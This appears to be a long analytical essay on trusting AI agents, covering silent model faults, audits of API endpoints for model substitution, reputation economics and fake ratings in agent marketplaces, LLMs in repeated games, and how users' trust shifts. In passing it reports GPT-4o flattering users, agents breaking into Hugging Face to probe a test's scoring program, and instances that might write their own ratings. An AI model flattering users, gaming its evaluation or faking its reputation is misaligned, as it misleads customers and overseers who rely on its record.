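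InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the bugs' effects first looked like normal variation in performance. A single customer would struggle to notice such a fault. Suppose a version normally fails on 1 per cent of tasks, but on 5 per cent of those affected by a fault. If the fault reaches 16 per cent of requests, the overall failure rate rises to about 1.6 per cent. A firm with 500 tasks a week would see about eight failures instead of five, but chance alone produces eight or more in about one ordinary week in eight. Anthropic could have seen the pattern only by combining results from many customers, and according to The Decoder, it admitted that the problems went unnoticed internally for too long.

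Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that "we never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". Users had suspected such reductions but had no way to check. The faults arguably left the weights' record unharmed, but customers pay for answers, and some answers were worse. An owner whose agent failed in those weeks would therefore need to know when the faults occurred before deciding whether to blame the version.

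### Does an interface serve the model it names?

Many firms use a model through a company other than its developer and see only the text it returns. That company can save money by running a smaller model, or by storing the weights with fewer digits (quantising them), while charging for the original.

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually gave their model family and developer but were unreliable about their size or precision. A provider can also tell a model to answer as another. When the researchers told three models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly far less often.

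Gao and colleagues compared the texts instead. They collected replies from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, then counted how many positions in each pair of replies held the same word or character. Suppose, in a toy example, that the trusted copy replies "the bill is paid" and "the bill was paid", while the endpoint replies "your invoice is paid" and "your invoice was paid". The two replies from each source match in three places. Replies from different sources match in only one or two places, 1.5 on average. The test statistic adds the two averages within sources and subtracts twice the average between them:

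3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3.

If both sources were the same model, the result would usually be near zero. To judge whether 3 is large, the test pools the replies, splits them in other ways and repeats the calculation. The two other ways of pairing these four replies give 0 and −3, so the actual split gives the highest result. But with only three possible splits, that would happen by chance one time in three, so a real test needs many more replies.

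In simulations with about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected quantised or secretly watermarked versions with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies offered for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints passed, and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

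A difference doesn't prove deceit, since a provider may have set a parameter wrongly. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could still pass by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the real model, or by replacing the model for only some requests. API-TAIL tests for replacement on only some requests. It runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each reply would be coming from that model. It adjusts a single temperature for the whole batch, to allow for a provider's ordinary choice of settings, and counts the replies that are still far too surprising.

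TokenRhythm tried this on 26 endpoints that it considered honest and raised false alarms in at most 6.9 per cent of audits of any one of them. When a provider replaced 10 per cent of replies, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 trials. In the company's comparison, Gao and colleagues' test never detected such a substitution once the researchers had allowed for the same range of honest settings. API-TAIL caught a swap to the previous release of the same model 69 per cent of the time when one provider ran the older release, but never when the developer ran it. It also requires the weights of the claimed model, so only the developer can use it to check a model whose weights are secret.

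In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow" services, which resell access to leading models in places or at prices that the developers don't offer. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. They used LLMmap, a method that sends a model chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models to find the closest match. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model with public weights. In a controlled trial, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest endpoints, so about one of the 11 mismatches would be expected by chance. In the same trial, Gao and colleagues' test missed 18.67 per cent of substitutions.

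Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have proved substitution or intent. In one of their tests, though, even a correct identification was a poor guide to performance. All three resellers' endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but on questions from the US medical licensing exam they answered only about 37 per cent correctly, compared with 83.82 per cent for Google's own service. The way the resellers ran the model or passed on the questions had apparently reduced its accuracy, though the researchers could not establish the cause. A firm that checked only the model's identity would have credited these endpoints with Google's record. It would have learned more by running a hundred of its own tasks through the endpoint.

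Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can provide signed evidence of the software running inside them. This evidence would be stronger than a guess based on text, but providers would have to adopt the technology, and it would not show that the version is good at the customer's work.

### What a new version inherits

When a developer replaces a version, an owner wants to know how much of the old record still applies. Gao and colleagues found that Llama 3 and 3.1 produced similar text but some GPT generations did not, which they thought might reflect different training. So a successor's name is a poor guide to how closely it resembles its predecessor. Similarity of text is also only a moderate guide to similarity of performance, explaining about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences between the endpoints they tested on programming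 tasks.

A model's failures may carry over to its successor more reliably than its successes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared a Llama 3.2 model that can read images with the Llama 3.1 language model it appears to be based on. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. An owner who moves an agent to a successor should therefore keep every known failure as a test. Past successes deserve less credit. GPT-4o had behaved acceptably until an update, released under the same name, made it flatter users.

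While both versions are available, the owner can run them on the same tasks. For example, the furniture maker could give both 1,000 old invoices that it already knows how to handle correctly.

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 982 | 6 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 2 |

The new version fails eight times and the old one twelve, but this is weak evidence that the new one is better. The versions differ on only 16 invoices, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would arise by chance about 45 per cent of the time. The six invoices that only the new version gets wrong are more informative. If all six came from one supplier, the new version probably has a weakness with that supplier's invoices that the old one lacked, and the firm can check them by hand.

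If the comparison finds nothing alarming, the firm might count each of the old version's tasks as a tenth of a task by the new one. The old version's 3,000 clean invoices would then count as 300, and after processing 300 clean invoices itself, the new version would have a bound of about 0.5 per cent. The fraction is a matter of judgement, and the firm might reasonably choose a higher one for reading amounts than for handling suspicious requests. The firm also has to make the comparison while the old version is still available.

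Developers publish several things that help with the transition. Model cards report a new version's test results, but on the developer's tasks rather than the customer's. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, but a released model may not behave that way. According to Fortune, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the Spec had an entire section against sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o. Changelogs are more specific, but they depend on the provider's willingness to disclose changes. Gao and colleagues found that only two of the nine companies they audited disclosed optimisations that could alter a model's output.

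A dated name is more useful because outsiders can check whether it still refers to the same model. Between June and December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on OpenAI's own interface, but they did detect a change in an endpoint named only gpt-4o on Microsoft's Azure service.

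## Can reputation scores discipline agents that are cheap to replace?

A version's track record misleads people when the model changes but the name stays the same. In open marketplaces for agents, an owner can also keep the agent and change its name. Customers see a name, a description and a score, and if the score is bad, the owner can register the same agent again within minutes. This is called whitewashing, and economists worried about whitewashing on auction sites and hobby forums long before language-model agents existed.

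### Why newcomers pay when names are free

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large online community whose members are paired at random each period to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. A member who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. After each period, some members leave for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

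If members cannot change their names, they can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who cheated without cause in the previous period. This fails when new names are free, because a cheat can return under a new name and be treated as a newcomer. The community could instead threaten to end all cooperation forever after one act of cheating, which works in theory. But in a large community someone will soon cheat by accident or for fun, and cooperation would end for everyone.

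An arrangement that survives such mistakes is harder on newcomers. They cooperate with established members, who cheat them part of the time. Friedman and Resnick call this paying your dues. Suppose that 10 per cent of members leave each period. An established member who cheats when she is supposed to cooperate gains 1 point but starts again as a newcomer, so newcomers must do badly enough to deter her. By the paper's formula, this requires established members to cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings. A newcomer can then expect to lose 0.05 points in her first period, while an established member can expect to gain 1.06, a difference of 1.11 points. The cheat has only a 90 per cent chance of still being a member in the next period, so her expected loss is 1 point, which equals her gain from cheating.

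Members average about 0.95 points a period under this arrangement instead of 1. The overall loss is modest, but it falls on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better if the community is large, mistakes are rare but do happen, and fewer than 30 per cent of members leave each period. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone.) Under any convention, newcomers have to do worse than established members on average, or somebody will cheat and come back as a newcomer. The least harmful way to create that gap is for established members to cheat newcomers, since the newcomer loses 2 points and the established member gains 1, so the community loses only 1. If newcomers cheated one another instead, each pair would lose 2 points in total. Waiving the dues whenever nobody cheated in the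 previous period would rarely help, because in a large community somebody nearly always cheats, if only by accident.

The dues can take many forms. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send his card first and hope the other would reciprocate. A marketplace for agents might likewise give new agents small jobs and hold back their payments for longer.

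The result also limits what can usefully hold the name. If every instance had its own name, each would be a newcomer on its only job, and no established members would exist to collect dues or have anything to lose. The name therefore has to belong to something that lasts for many jobs, such as a configured agent or its owner.

### Paid names and one name per person

A marketplace can collect the dues directly by charging for each new name. A fee is more efficient than letting members cheat newcomers, because someone receives the money. But the same fee has to deter people with very different means. Suppose a rich member feels the loss of a given sum a hundredth as much as a poor one. To outweigh the gain from cheating, the fee must lower the rich member's payoff by about 1.1 points, and the same sum would then lower the poor member's by about 111. Membership lasts ten periods on average and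 is worth only 10 points over that time, so the poor member stays away. A fee that a hobbyist can afford for an agent won't deter a company or a criminal whose agent handles large payments.

Another possibility is a deposit that the holder forfeits for proven misconduct, but someone then has to decide what counts as proof. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees because internet users often distrust central authorities.

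They propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once in each community. An intermediary checks who is applying and refuses a second application. To protect privacy, it signs the new identifier without seeing it, much as someone can sign a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper and leave a signature on the letter inside. Members may still join under an ordinary name, but the others will cheat them, so people who intend to behave well have no reason to choose one. This makes full cooperation possible again, apart from mistakes, without requiring anyone to reveal a real name.

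The once-only identifier would have to belong to the agent's owner, who could otherwise register a thousand configured agents and drop them one by one. In the Chinese identity system described earlier, businesses can't see who owns an agent, so a cheat could probably return with a new agent until a legal authority stepped in. A once-only identifier for owners would prevent this, but all of an owner's agents would then share one reputation. It would still fail against a fraudster who pays other people to apply for identifiers in their own names.

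### Reputation as something to cash in

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a cheat gains the same amount however good her reputation is. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) drops this assumption, because customers entrust more money to an agent with a better reputation. Its model describes reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is how good the ratings are, and the maturity is how much evidence supports them, so a perfect score from two customers has a high level and low maturity. Together they determine how much business customers entrust to the agent in each period.

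In each period, the agent's owner chooses whether to work honestly or cheat. An honest owner earns a fee on the volume, less the cost of doing the job well. An owner who cheats takes a share of the volume, then either continues with a damaged reputation or pays to start again under a new name with almost no reputation. The marketplace can also require owners to post a stake proportional to the volume, which they lose if they cheat. The stake also costs honest owners something, because they could have used the money elsewhere.

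Suppose a cheat can take 50 per cent of the volume, the honest fee is 5 per cent, starting again costs 0.05, and tying up money costs 2 per cent of the stake per period. Set the volume at 1, the most an agent can attract. If the stake is *s*, cheating brings in 0.5 − *s* − 0.05 in this period, and honest work brings in 0.05 − 0.02*s*. They are equal when

0.45 − *s* = 0.05 − 0.02*s*, or *s* = 0.40/0.98 ≈ 0.41.

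| Stake, as a share of volume | From cheating this period | From honest work this period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.046 |
| 0.408 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 0.45 | 0.000 | 0.041 |

An agent entrusted with €10,000 of customers' money would thus need a stake of about €4,100. This comparison leaves out the future income an agent gives up by cheating, which may make a smaller stake enough. It also leaves out the money the agent saves by not doing the job well, which may mean the stake has to be larger.

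### Why a good reputation both restrains and tempts

An agent with a better reputation has more future income to lose by cheating, but it also has access to more of its customers' money. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the owner values future income relative to current income. Gatta and colleagues express this as a discount factor, the present value of 1 euro due in the next period. It is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often.

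The table applies explicit formulas, derived for reputations that change very slowly, to the same figures without a stake. After cheating, the agent starts again at a volume of 0.01 and works honestly at that level.

| Volume | Cheating, discount factor 0.8 | Honesty, discount factor 0.8 | Cheating, discount factor 0.95 | Honesty, discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
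| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, honest work is worth more than cheating at every volume, and its advantage grows as the reputation improves. At 0.8, an owner does better to stay honest while the agent is small and to cheat once its volume passes about 0.19. Customers would see this agent behave perfectly until it held enough of their money to be worth stealing. Until then its record would look the same as an honest agent's, so the marketplace can't use the record to tell which kind of owner it is dealing with.

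Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, with reputations that change at various speeds. Larger stakes and higher discount factors generally narrowed the range of reputations at which cheating is profitable. In one set of runs, reputation changed slowly, a cheat could take 70 per cent of the volume, and the honest fee was 6 per cent. A stake of at most 0.3 was enough to remove the temptation at every reputation, compared with about 0.61 under the one-period calculation, so future income replaced about half the stake. As reputations changed faster, the explicit formulas became less accurate, and temptation no longer always rose or always fell with reputation.

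Cheating was generally profitable at fewer reputation levels when an agent that cheated had to start again under a new name than when it could keep its old name with worse ratings. Starting again was the harsher punishment because the agent lost all of its history rather than part of it. A marketplace that lets a long record soften the penalty for serious fraud may therefore encourage fraud by its best-established agents.

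A larger stake can also increase the temptation to cheat at some reputations, if tying up money is expensive compared with how much the owner discounts the future. In the slow-changing case, though, it never makes cheating profitable where it wasn't before. Larger stakes also lead honest owners to put less effort into quality, since each unit of future business is worth less to them. Effort also falls as the score rises, because there is less to gain from improving it, but increases with the length of the record. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a marketplace should set the lowest stake that prevents fraud.

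These results are purely theoretical, and the model assumes that a cheat's reputation falls and that good ratings come from good work. Neither assumption is safe if the owner can also write the ratings.

### What the agent registers contain

Since January 2026, anyone has been able to register an agent under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registers on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and nobody can secretly rewrite. One register assigns identities to agents and another collects ratings. A third is meant for independent checks of agents' work, but it was not yet in use by mid-May. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every entry made by 13 May on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The data include 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

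| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as suspect | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers' | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

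Most registered identities were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent had never pointed to any description of the agent, and 446 bulk transactions had created nearly half of all the entries. Some of this is innocent, since platforms register agents in bulk for their customers. Only 3 to 15 per cent listed a service, and the figures don't show whether those services responded. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered agents by October, but the earlier figures give little reason to treat that as a count of working agents.

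The ratings are even less useful. An owner can't rate its agent from the account that owns it, but can open another account and rate it from there. The standard doesn't require proof that the reviewer used the agent. It also doesn't set a rating scale, so under the same label some reviewers gave marks out of 5 and others out of 100, while on Base hundreds of entries recorded revenue in dollars.

A single such entry can distort an agent's average rating. If an agent has nine ratings averaging 80, they total 720. One more rating of 230 brings the total to 950 and the average to 95, while a rating of −720 brings the average to 0. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 helps less than one might expect, because most agents have few ratings. For the median agent on each blockchain,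 one extra rating of 100 was enough to raise the average above 90.

The fraud therefore costs only the fee for writing one entry. Xiong and colleagues estimate from payments they could trace to a single agent that the median agent on Base had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of moving its score. Few people would bother to steal 70 cents, but moving a score costs no more when an agent handles larger sums.

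To find suspect reviewers, the researchers traced the first money paid into each reviewer's account and flagged groups whose accounts led back to the same source. This is a heuristic, since strangers can receive their first funds from the same place, but the behaviour of the largest groups supports it. Their members moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores under the same labels. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so flagged reviewers did not always inflate scores.

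Fake ratings undermine both earlier models. Newcomers' dues deter cheating only because a good history takes time to earn. If an owner can buy one for a few cents, a cheat can return as an apparently established agent and skip the dues. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a cheat who recovers its full reputation at once loses no future income, so the one-period calculation is roughly correct. With a restart cost of zero, the required stake rises from 0.41 to about 0.46 of the volume, and reputation does nothing to deter cheating.

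### Making a reputation expensive to fake

The most modest remedy is to average ratings more carefully. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cairn, a service through which agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. A new entry starts at 0.5 with a confidence of zero. One rating of 0 lowers the score only to 0.458, so a single hostile or friendly rater has little effect. Ratings also lose half their weight every three days.

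The researchers tested the scoring with simulated agents that behaved in fixed ways, such as always answering wrongly or slandering all other agents by giving them the worst rating. The scores were reliable while most raters were honest, but failed abruptly when slanderers approached half. This is a serious limit where one person can open any number of accounts. Cairn requires raters to have a key but does not claim to establish who they are.

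Avoiding badly rated agents also caused a problem in the simulation. The service identified nearly all the liars when agents chose partners at random, but almost none when agents refused to deal with anyone whose score was below a threshold. Nobody was using the liars any more, so they received no new bad ratings, and their old ones faded within days. An owner in such a market doesn't need to change an agent's name to escape its bad ratings, since waiting a week has much the same effect.

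*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments instead of ratings as evidence. Its data come from x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services automatically. Between late March and late August 2026, x402 carried 66 million payments worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. The researchers work for Circle, the company behind the digital dollar that most of these payments use.

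Anduin rates a seller separately for each buyer, starting from sellers that the buyer already pays. Suppose the furniture maker's agent has paid a translation service $10 and is considering a customs-data service it has never used. Another buyer has paid the translation service $4 and the customs service $50. The smallest amount along this path is $4, so under Anduin's strictest method the customs service gets a score of 4. If a fraudster owns the customs service, he can invent a thousand buyers and have them pay him $50 each, since the money comes back to him. But those payments add nothing to the score unless the invented buyers also pay real money to the translation service, which he doesn't own.

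The strictest method gives many sellers the same score, so the researchers also designed two looser ones that distinguish better between sellers. They tested how well each method predicted the next new seller that each of 813 buyers would pay. The best method ranked that seller first for 23.6 per cent of buyers, compared with 3.7 per cent for a simple count of each seller's customers. An attacker would have had to spend about 20 per cent of what the buyers had spent to manipulate the best method, compared with 0.9 per cent for a standard recommendation method.

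Twenty per cent may still be a small sum. The average buyer in the dataset spent about $37 in five months, and a fifth of that is $7.50. The protection also depends on the attacker not owning any seller that the buyer already pays. A patient fraudster could first run a cheap and honest translation service, then use it to introduce the dishonest one. Gatta and colleagues' model predicts this strategy for an impatient owner whose agent has grown large enough. And a payment shows only that somebody bought the service, so a buyer who got bad data leaves the same record as a satisfied one unless she stops buying.

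AgentValve limits how much a buyer can lose instead of ranking sellers. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if there is enough unused trust along the paths from buyer to seller. Suppose two honest agents each extend €10 of trust to agents that a fraudster controls, and nobody else trusts him. Even if he creates 10,000 more identities that trust each other without limit, honest buyers can lose at most €20 to him in total. AgentValve reserves the trust a payment uses until the payment is resolved. Good or neutral feedback then releases that trust, and bad feedback permanently removes it.

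A fraudster could pose as a buyer and harm honest sellers by leaving bad feedback. The rules therefore let him gain honest agents' trust only after he has paid honest sellers and rated them well, and they limit the number of links in each path. With a limit of four, each euro he pays lets him destroy at most €3 of trust between honest agents.

Zhang, Luo and Kate tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. With up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable for the furniture maker's €1,840 invoice but several times the value of the median x402 payment. The system also relies on founding agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and a new seller pays one of them for its first connection. This is the entry fee Friedman and Resnick described a quarter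 of a century earlier, and it poses the same difficulty in choosing the amount.

### Do language models respond to reputation?

All of these systems treat the agent as a player that weighs gains against losses. To test whether language models play repeated games this way, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and classic fixed strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Strategies that scored well became more common in later stages of each tournament.

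Google's Gemini models exploited opponents who always cooperated and retaliated against those who cheated. They also cooperated much less when a match was likely to end soon, which is the recommended strategy in the theory of repeated games. OpenAI's models went on cooperating and did badly among hostile opponents as a result. Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to resume cooperation after being cheated. In nearly 32,000 written explanations of their moves, the models discussed both how long the match might last and what the opponent was likely to do. The researchers could compare these explanations with the actual moves.

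The chance of meeting again can influence a model's choices, and how much depends on the model. This is a problem for anyone who employs short-lived agents, since a model that cooperates because the match will continue may stop when it learns from its instructions that this is its only job. Models that cooperate regardless avoid this problem, but they are easier to exploit.

Reputation also has an effect, at least in games. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents decided how much to give one another after seeing what the recipient had recently done. Successive generations of agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did considerably better than those on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and agents on GPT-4o did worst. These models are now old, and the results also varied between runs of the same model. More recent studies cited in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent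 Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that cooperation among self-interested agents can collapse, and that reputation and gossip can help restore it.

In these experiments the model reads the history, makes the choice and receives the points, so we can learn little from them about a market in which somebody else receives the money. By the time the purchasing agent's score falls, the instance that caused the drop has ended, and the furniture maker loses the business. Gatta and colleagues leave open whether the agent or "the entity controlling it" makes the choice in their model. This makes no difference to their arithmetic, but it determines what a marketplace has to do to influence the choice.

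An owner who earns money from a good score can protect it the way she protects her firm's name, and the agent's work will improve even if its instances have no information about the score. An owner who has decided to cash in on the score can instruct the agent to cheat. The model's own dispositions then matter most, because it may refuse. But the owner can look for another model that will comply, or train one from weights that anyone can download.

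Owners might also tell each instance its score and the consequences of a bad rating. The games suggest that some models would then behave differently. They might not work more carefully, though, because an instance trying to protect its score could also ask customers for good ratings or write some itself, and a false rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how their test's scoring program worked, which is a discouraging precedent for showing agents their scores.

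An experiment could separate the two responses. It would first hold the owner's earnings fixed and change only what the instance reads about its reputation, then hold the instance's instructions fixed and change what the owner earns from a good score. If most of the improvement came from changing the owner's earnings, the marketplace could ignore how the model responds to reputation and concentrate on preventing owners from returning under another name. Stakes already work through the owner, who puts up the money and will still be there to lose it when someone proves that the agent cheated.

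## What do people trust when the agent does not last?

Marketplaces give their customers a score for an agent, but most people who work with one have only their own experience of it. Maria, the accounts clerk, may have sent the purchasing agent a request every working day for a year. If so, at least 250 instances have earned whatever trust she has in it, and none of them will handle tomorrow's request. Her trust must rest on something that lasts longer, which could be one long conversation, a persona with a familiar manner, the product's name, the company behind it, or AI in general. Each of these can change while the others stay the same, so one way to find out which people trust is to see what happens to their trust when one changes or disappoints them.

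### Judging all AIs by one

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether one AI's misconduct lowers people's opinion of other AIs. In the first experiment, 727 Americans read a short story about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got into trouble. In the neutral version, it downloaded ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do wrong things, such as breaking the law, and rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general in the same way. The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs in general and humans in general.

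The table gives the average ratings of each group on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher number means a worse opinion.

| Group | After neutral conduct | After misconduct | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

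In the first experiment, the misconduct made people judge both groups more harshly, and the two increases did not differ significantly. In the second, it made them judge AIs as a group more harshly, but not humans as a group. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and suggest that people see AIs as more like one another than humans are.

The double standard looks less severe in the first two columns. Participants began with a much worse opinion of humans than of AIs, and even after Ezal's sabotage they thought AIs in general less likely to do wrong than humans. One story can hardly change an opinion of humanity formed over a lifetime, whereas many participants had little experience of AIs. The experiments measured moral judgements about imaginary assistants, so we can't tell from them whether anyone would go on to use AI less.

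Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments directly, but other researchers have found that one system's errors can affect how people judge others. Manoli and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, in which an AI's mistake in a government welfare programme counted more against other AIs than an official's mistake counted against other people. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect found by Richardson and colleagues, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

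Some spillover is reasonable. One instance's misconduct is strong evidence about other instances of the same model version and weaker evidence about another developer's model, while a human assistant's sabotage is little evidence about the next assistant. But participants could not judge how closely Ezal was related to any other AI, and a customer who reads about a rogue agent in the news often can't either. This spillover is the nearest thing to evidence for the possibility raised earlier, that a careful firm's first agent is trusted less because of what other firms' agents did.

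When a named person works alongside the AI, people seem to direct their distrust at the person. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged a technician who had AI support. Failure lowered their trust in the technician but had no significant effect on their trust in the AI. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) likewise found that an adviser's errors lowered trust in the adviser, and that whether or how an AI intervened made no significant difference. In both studies the human made the error, so neither shows whom people would distrust if the AI erred and the human failed to notice.

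### When a better version makes the team worse

Opinions of AI in general probably change slowly, but an owner can replace a model version overnight. Someone who has used an agent for a year knows roughly how often it errs and where, but an update can change where it errs.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, showed this with a simple game. Players sorted boxes into defective and sound ones with the help of an AI called Marvin. For each box they could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or obtain the correct answer and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even. But players could learn where it went wrong, for example on all boxes that were both blue and square. Halfway through the 150 boxes, an update raised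 its accuracy to 85 per cent.

A player who has learned the pattern perfectly accepts Marvin's answer on the 80 of every 100 boxes he gets right and checks the other 20. The table shows what she earns on the next 100 boxes if she keeps doing this after different updates. The last column gives what Bansal and colleagues call the compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right.

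| Marvin | Errors among the 20 she checks | Errors among the 80 she accepts | Earnings per 100 boxes | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 80% accurate | 20 | 0 | $3.20 | |
| Update with no new errors, 85% | 15 | 0 | $3.20 | 1 |
| Update with 5 new errors, 85% | 10 | 5 | $2.20 | 0.94 |
| Update with 15 new errors, 85% | 0 | 15 | $0.20 | 0.81 |

All three updates are equally accurate, but in the game only those without new errors improved the results. Players whose Marvin made new errors did worse than players who received no update, because they had to learn the pattern again. A user who knows only the accuracy would expect all three updates to help.

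Ordinary training does nothing to stop a new model from making errors on cases the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second classifier was always better, but its compatibility scores with the first ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Adding a training penalty for new errors of this kind raised the score and, up to a point, reduced accuracy only slightly.

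When the furniture maker compared two versions on 1,000 old invoices, the new version correctly handled 982 of the 988 that the old one got right, a compatibility score of 0.994. The other six are especially dangerous because Maria has learned not to check invoices like these. She also finds out about errors much later than a player in the game, who saw the result after every box. A supplier may take a week to complain about a missing payment.

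People change their minds slowly even with immediate feedback. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work on grammar, travel planning and questions about images with a scripted AI whose accuracy was fixed for each task. Participants adjusted their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, would require. Suppose Maria believes that the agent is right 80 per cent of the time, with as much confidence as if she had seen 8 successes in 10 cases. A new version gets 4 of the next 10 cases right. By Bayes' rule she should now expect (8 + 4)/20, or 60 per cent. If she adjusted only half as far, she would expect 70 per cent.

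Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished one task 10 points more optimistic about the AI started the next 3 or 4 points more optimistic, although accuracy on one task was no guide to accuracy on another. They relied on the AI based on their beliefs about it rather than its performance. The experiment did not include an update, but an update puts users in a similar position, because the AI's name stays the same while its reliability changes. Other research, which Biswas and colleagues also cite, has found the opposite reaction, where people abandon an algorithm after seeing a few errors even though it is still better than the alternative. Which reaction prevails may depend on how noticeable the errors are.

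Maria's trust was warranted as long as it matched what the old version could do. After the update she may trust the agent just as much, but that trust is now warranted only as far as the new version's performance supports it.

### What memory does to trust

Some people assume that an agent remembers them. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes users who referred to earlier conversations that the model could not see. One asked whether the model remembered their last conversation and moved on to a new task when it said no, but others had more trouble.

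Memory has clear benefits for work. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) compared agents with and without memory of a user's preferences over 20 sessions. With memory, users were satisfied in fewer turns, and their overall satisfaction rose from session to session. The study measured success, effort and satisfaction rather than trust, but users would have had good reason to rely more on the agent with memory.

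The evidence on trust itself is weaker. According to *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026), a chatbot called RECALLbot increased people's trust and their willingness to talk about themselves. But RECALLbot also disclosed things about itself and let users control what it stored, so its memory may not have been the cause. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion agent for 14 days. They rated it as slightly more helpful in the second week, and their opening accounts of what was on their minds grew about 3.4 per cent shorter each day, or roughly a third over the two weeks. They may have trusted the agent to know the background by then, or they may have grown tired of writing. The study had no comparison group whose agent forgot everything, so it can't show which explanation is right.

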